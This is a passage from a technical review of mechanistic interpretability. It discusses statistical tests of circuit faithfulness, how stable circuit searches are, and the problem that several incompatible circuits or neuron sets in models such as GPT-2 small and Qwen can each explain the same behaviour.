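- *Minimality* asks whether every edge matters. The researchers add random paths to the circuit and measure the effect of removing an edge from them. An edge that belongs to the circuit should usually have a larger effect. This test includes a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

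The tests covered six circuits. Two came from networks compiled with Tracr. Two others, the induction circuit (which continues repeated text) and the Python documentation circuit, came from very small transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
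| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes when the data don't show a violation, so it is more likely to pass when there are few data. If a circuit is permitted to beat the model on up to 60% of prompts, one that wins on 7 out of 10 passes, because its true rate could easily be within the limit, but one that wins on 700 out of 1,000 fails. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss real violations.

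A failure can also be less serious than it sounds. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit's logit difference is higher than the model's, but ignores by how much, so a circuit that was always 0.001 lower would fail. A circuit with huge errors would pass if half of them were too high and half too low. The test result is useful only when reported with the size of the errors.

The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were still each significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But Shi and colleagues removed about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and 50% of the Greater-Than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness, so both circuits could be smaller.

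### Repeating the search

All these tests take the circuit as given, but the search that found it also depended on a sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the results of gradient-based searches change. When they patched each edge exactly in GPT-2 small, its effect varied between prompts by about half its average size. The variation was often larger than the average when they estimated the effect with edge attribution patching (EAP) instead.

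They then repeated the search with EAP-IG, the version that averages gradients, on 100 resampled datasets for each of three models and three tasks. They drew the prompts at random from the original set, with repeats allowed. The average overlap between circuits, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit, was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 edges with that overlap would share about 72. The overlap was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for reworded prompts, though the rewording experiment left out one task. Resampling typically omits over a third of the original prompts, so it may exaggerate how much a circuit would change on a new dataset of full size.

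Changing the settings of the search had larger effects. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one IOI circuit had an overlap of only 0.071 with the most typical one. But the two circuits had only nine and six edges, so this overlap means that they shared one edge. Both disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Unstable results are less surprising when none of the circuits explains the behaviour well.

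Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resamples. Circuits with a lower overlap may still represent the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, repeated searches on the same kind of input returned different circuits that worked equally well, probably because some edges were redundant and each search kept only some of them. The paper recommends keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

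*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) turns this advice into a guarantee. Its method repeats the search on random subsets of the data and keeps an edge only if it appears in more than a set share of the runs. For example, if each subset omits 90% of the prompts on average and the required share is 90%, adding, removing or replacing up to four prompts won't change the decision about that edge. The guarantee holds at a confidence level chosen in advance. On language tasks, the certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. But if the search consistently selects an edge for a bad reason, such as an unsuitable replacement value, the method will certify that edge too.

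### Precise answers to the wrong question

Statisticians distinguish estimation, which is measuring a quantity accurately, from identification, which is establishing that the quantity is the one needed to answer the question. Asiaee says that certification solves only the estimation problem.

The network that adds $a$, $b$ and $c$ stores $a + b$. For some pairs of inputs, the false hypothesis that it stores $b + c$ predicts the same output as the true one. If a researcher tests only those pairs, the false hypothesis has an IIA of 100%. More runs narrow the margin of error, from 0.05 after 738 runs to about 0.001 after a million. Both intervals are correct, because the IIA on those pairs is 100%, so the researcher can discover the mistake only by testing other pairs.

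*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates estimation error from three problems that more runs can't solve. Every explanation under consideration may fit the network badly, several incompatible explanations may fit it equally well, or the score may measure something other than what the claim is about. Narrowing the range of interventions can't reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, and may increase it. Widening the range may eliminate some of them, but only if it includes an intervention on which their predictions differ.

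## What to conclude when several explanations pass

Two explanations that contradict each other may both score perfectly, even with enough runs to make the margin of error tiny. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would leave only one possible value for it. Suppose we know that $y = (a+b)x$, and every measurement gives $y = 5x$. Then $a+b$ must be 5, so the sum is identifiable. But more measurements of $x$ and $y$ can't determine $a$ and $b$ separately, because 2 and 3 fit as well as 1 and 4.

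Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call an explanation of a neural network identifiable under a set of tests if it is the only one that passes them. Two explanations can both be correct if they answer different questions or describe the same process in more or less detail. They are incompatible if they cover the same behaviour in the same kind of terms but describe different algorithms or place the algorithm in different parts of the network.

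### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues trained networks small enough for the team to list the candidate explanations. Their main example is a network that computes "exclusive or" (XOR) and has two hidden layers of three neurons each.

They first ran every possible circuit without the network's other neurons and connections. Eighty-five got every answer right. They then tried to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose value always fits the neuron's activation. The circuits had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

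One circuit can have several interpretations. A simpler network, for example, has three hidden neurons, and its output is half the sum of the first two minus twice the third.

| Inputs | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

To interpret neuron 1 as a gate, we have to decide which activations count as "on". It is an OR gate if activations of 1 and 2 both count, and an AND gate if only 2 does. The same is true of neuron 2. At least one of the two neurons has to be OR, since otherwise all three gates would be off for both (0, 0) and (0, 1), which need different outputs. That leaves three consistent readings, which differ in what neurons 1 and 2 represent. The number of choices multiplies with extra layers.

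Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for neurons that act like its variables. For the XOR network, they tried two algorithms and found 159 mappings with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, counting a mapping only if no broader one included it. Both algorithms had perfect mappings, and a single algorithm could be mapped perfectly onto several parts of the network. These mappings only sort activations into 0s and 1s, so several explanations can pass even without the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues studied.

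Larger networks had more explanations. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median network had 38 circuit readings and 8 perfect mappings. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700, excluding networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading. The true counts of circuit readings are probably higher, because the search skipped the largest circuits.

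A more realistic network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had the same problem. Its last few layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the full network, so the full network has at least 3,209.

The circuit counts overstate the disagreement, since two circuits that differ by one useless connection count as separate explanations. The test for circuits was also lenient, because it only compared answers on ordinary inputs. Patching tests can distinguish circuits that give the same answers, as they did for subcircuits 34 and 44 in the earlier XOR experiment. The 159 mappings are more worrying because they passed an intervention test.

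### Two subgraphs of GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for rival explanations of how GPT-2 small does the indirect object identification (IOI) task. They trained a mask to select edges that can do the task when every other edge carries zero, and they call such a subgraph a sheaf. The training also rewarded masks when removing the selected edges left the rest of the network unable to do the task.

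They then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. If $R$ is the set of edges in the subgraph they already had, $E$ is the set of all edges, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is roughly the probability that the new mask keeps edge $e$, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R}\sigma(l_e).$$

The search already applies a small penalty for every edge it keeps. Edges in $R$ now get an extra penalty, so the new mask includes one only if the alternatives do the task worse.

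| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| IOI accuracy with everything else zeroed | 100% | 100% |
| IOI accuracy of the network without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two subgraphs share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. On eight other tasks, Chen and colleagues found pairs with accuracies of 91% to 100% that overlapped by 5% to 11%. They describe overlaps of this size as close to chance. For IOI, two random sets of these sizes would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,491 = 46 edges. The real overlap is about twice that, even though the search was designed to avoid overlap, so some edges seem hard to replace.

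The last row of the table is also evidence against A and B being independent mechanisms. If each could do the task inside the normal network, removing A should lower accuracy only slightly, since 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges would remain. Instead, accuracy falls to about what guessing between the two names would give. Either the shared edges are essential, or B works only when the rest of the network is switched off.

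Repeating the search 20 times produced subgraphs with 929 edges on average, and only 11 edges appeared in all of them. Twenty random subgraphs of that size would almost never share even one edge. The model also gets more than 90% of IOI sentences right with everything but those 11 edges zeroed. Both findings are what we'd expect from a common core, though Chen and colleagues take the small overlap as evidence against one.

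### The three-edge subgraph

Tests on subsets of the 11 edges showed that three of them together reach 86.7% accuracy without the other eight. These three run from the input to the first MLP, from that MLP to the part of head L10H7 that determines what it copies, and from L10H7 to the output.

This result is strange because L10H7 is a Negative Name Mover Head, and these heads normally make the right name less likely. It probably happens because zeroing the other edges changes what the head does. Without the inputs that determine where it attends, L10H7 spreads its attention evenly over the sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so a head that lowers the logit of every name it copies will lower "John" about twice as much as "Mary". If that is right, the three edges solve the task, but by a method that the intact model doesn't use.

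Chen and colleagues argue that even these three edges aren't essential. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. When they barred the search from using all three, it found no subgraph with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. It did find good subgraphs when they split the sentences by the order of the names.

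Splitting the set of sentences by whether the answer is the first or second name makes the task much easier. In sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is always the first name, so a subgraph could succeed by choosing the first name every time, without detecting which name repeats. Good results on the separate halves therefore don't show that the model has another way of doing the whole task.

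### Finding a mechanism or building one

GPT-2 small has so many edges that the number of possible 1,000-edge subgraphs has more than 1,900 digits. A search through that many subgraphs may find one that works even though the model never uses it as a unit. Zeroing the other edges increases this risk because the remaining components receive inputs that never occur in normal runs.

Suppose four edges add 3, 2, 2 and 1 to the logit difference, for a total of 8. The edges that add 3 and 1 give a total of 4, and so do the two that add 2. These two sets have no edges in common, and both favour the right name. But the network doesn't have two mechanisms, because all four edges contribute to every answer. Measuring accuracy can't show this, since any positive total gives the right name. A test that required a total close to 8 would reject both sets.

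Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simplified transformer. They assume that the edges' contributions add up, that there is no normalisation, and that the right answer scores well above the alternatives. With enough edges, different subsets produce nearly the same total, and therefore the same answers. The theorem explains why a search can return many subgraphs, but it doesn't show that the model uses each one separately.

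Chen and colleagues' results for other search methods suggest that the scoring rule strongly affects how much the circuits overlap. They repeated a learned-mask method called Edge Pruning, which uses averages or values from corrupted prompts instead of zeros. When they scored only the IOI answer, the circuits averaged 320 edges and had 35 in common. When the circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, they averaged 499 edges and had 226 in common. Chen and colleagues attribute the better agreement to edges that preserve the general output rather than perform the task. A stricter score may also rule out many subgraphs that reach the right answer in an unusual way.

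Repeating the search on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights would help to show whether the search finds a mechanism already in the trained model or constructs one. The same control exposed the problem with flexible maps.

### The Lion King example

The same question applies to small groups of neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that most neurons in language models are understandable on their own. Yavuz describes one of the essay's demonstrations, in which Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. Removing 18 "Lion King" neurons changes the answer to "Simba" and lowers the probability of "Scar" to 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers leaves the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

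This shows that the group matters, but a smaller or different group might have had the same effect. Yavuz investigated this in three smaller models, using two-step questions. To answer "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", a model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz counted the answer as flipped if the logit for "Simba" rose above the logit for "Scar".

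| Model | Questions tested | Flipped by all 12 neurons | Flipped by either of two separate sets | Fewest neurons needed for the Lion King question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

Twelve random neurons never changed an answer. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each selected group of 12 neurons, so the fourth column covers every way of dividing the group. For the questions in that column, two sets with no neuron in common could each change the answer.

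The Lion King question is a poor example of this. In Llama and Gemma, every successful set has at least seven neurons, so two sets with no neurons in common can't fit into a group of 12. In Qwen, Yavuz generated text with four of the successful sets, and all four contained the same two neurons.

Separate sets were much more common when the right answer had only a small lead. They existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a lead of less than 4 logits, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results, so the exact split is only suggestive. But the pattern makes sense if the neurons' effects roughly add up, as they did here. Suppose changing either of two neurons reduces the lead by 3 logits, whatever the size of the lead. Changing one is enough to flip the answer if the lead is 2, but both must be changed if it is 5.

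Yavuz identified the separate sets from logits but didn't check them by generating text. Activations from a different two-step question typically reduced the lead by 85% to 92%, so part of the effect comes from disrupting the right answer rather than supplying "Simba". Yavuz recommends reporting the original lead, the sizes of the sufficient subsets, and the effect of activations from other questions, alongside the usual comparison with random neurons.

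### Demanding stricter tests

When several explanations pass, the obvious response is to make the tests harder. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving from IIA towards full causal abstraction, and asking for causal evidence that any component an explanation leaves out can be ignored. They also suggest combining several criteria, since an explanation that passes many different tests is more trustworthy.

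Covering more behaviours can also reduce the number of valid explanations. In small networks trained on logic gates, that number fell as the number of gates per network rose from one to four, but it didn't fall reliably after that. A network with more tasks probably has fewer spare neurons that could support a rival explanation.

Choosing the simplest explanation is less helpful. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in these experiments, and a difference of one neuron is a weak reason to reject a completely different algorithm. A test can also be too strict. If an explanation must reproduce every number the network computes, only the full network will pass, and that is what the researcher was trying to explain.

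### Accepting what predicts and controls

Pragmatists reply that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists can describe a pendulum with either Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which use different quantities but make the same predictions. Similarly, if two circuits both predict when a model will choose the wrong name, and both let an engineer correct the error, the engineer can use either.

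Méloux and colleagues think stating an explanation's purpose can settle some disputes. One of their examples is Makelov and colleagues' argument with Wu and colleagues over patching a direction. The direction may misrepresent how the network normally works but still be useful for predicting and controlling it.

This reply works only for uses that the tests cover. Suppose an explanation identifies one set of neurons that can switch a model from "Scar" to "Simba". An engineer can use the explanation to produce the switch, but protecting those neurons will not prevent it if a separate set can also cause it.

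### Treating different circuits as one mechanism

Two circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this with a copying task, in which a model that reads "A B C D … A B C" should predict "D". The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using common words in some prompts and rarer words in others. Circuits for words of similar frequency shared slightly more edges, which might suggest that rare words have their own mechanism.

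Further tests didn't support that idea. Some edges appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range, but adding them to the edges found in every range improved accuracy on other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of a circuit's performance. Internal values from a run on common words also worked in a run on rare ones. The researchers conclude that the search was selecting among interchangeable edges.

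They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. They confirmed by ablation that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and in those six the circuits differed in structure and in what they could do.

This is good evidence for the copying task, and a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. On the copying task, circuits for different frequency ranges overlapped by 37% to 76% on average. Chen and colleagues' subgraphs overlap far less, so the evidence doesn't settle whether they do the same thing. Finding out would require testing A and B on new kinds of sentences and swapping internal values between them.

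Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give a general definition of sameness. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can check every network, so they compare samples:

1. Make a variant of each model by changing components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect how it does the task.
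2. Check whether a model's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other model. Activations are close if a linear map can convert one set into the other.
3. Repeat this many times. The score is 0 if a model's own variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time.

They tried this on networks built to decide whether a list is a rearrangement of the numbers 1 to 10. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. On IOI, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This matches earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

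The method has the advantage that it can compare two models without a description of either algorithm. However, models in the same family share much of their design and training, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. Researchers also need to know which components lie outside the circuit to use the method, so it is less useful when the circuit itself is in dispute.

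### Accepting that the computation is spread out

Chen and colleagues prefer another conclusion, which they call the Distributive Dense Circuit Hypothesis. They think a model's behaviour comes from many partly redundant contributions, and that each small circuit is only one of many subsets of these contributions that can produce the behaviour. On this view, looking for a single correct circuit is a mistake, although the circuits researchers find are still causally relevant.

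A computation spread across many neurons can still be understandable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, and the model recalls it through several interpretable paths. An explanation of such a model would describe the kinds of contribution its neurons make and how they add up, instead of listing a few essential parts.

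This conclusion needs evidence from the intact model. It would be more convincing if experiments showed that the components in each subgraph contribute to the right answer during normal runs, and that removing more of them gradually weakens that answer. Finding many subgraphs that work alone isn't enough, because a powerful search would also produce them if it were creating new mechanisms.

### Experiments that separate the possibilities

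The four replies are compatible, and different ones may be right for different behaviours. If two circuits each reproduce a behaviour, further experiments can show how the circuits are related.

| What A and B may be | What to expect |
|---|---|
| Spare copies | Removing either from the intact network leaves the behaviour, and removing both ends it |
| Parts of one sum | Removing each lowers the logit difference, and the separate drops roughly add up |
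| Versions of one mechanism | Both succeed and fail on the same new inputs, and matching internal values can be swapped between them |
| Products of the search | They rely on activity that is absent from normal runs, or the search does as well on a network with random weights |

If these experiments don't settle the question, a researcher can still report what the surviving explanations have in common. In the opening example, we can't determine $a$ or $b$, but we know they add up to 5. The 20 subgraphs for IOI differ in thousands of edges but share 11. A claim about those 11 edges has more support than a claim about any complete subgraph, though it still has to pass tests that don't rely on zeroing everything else.
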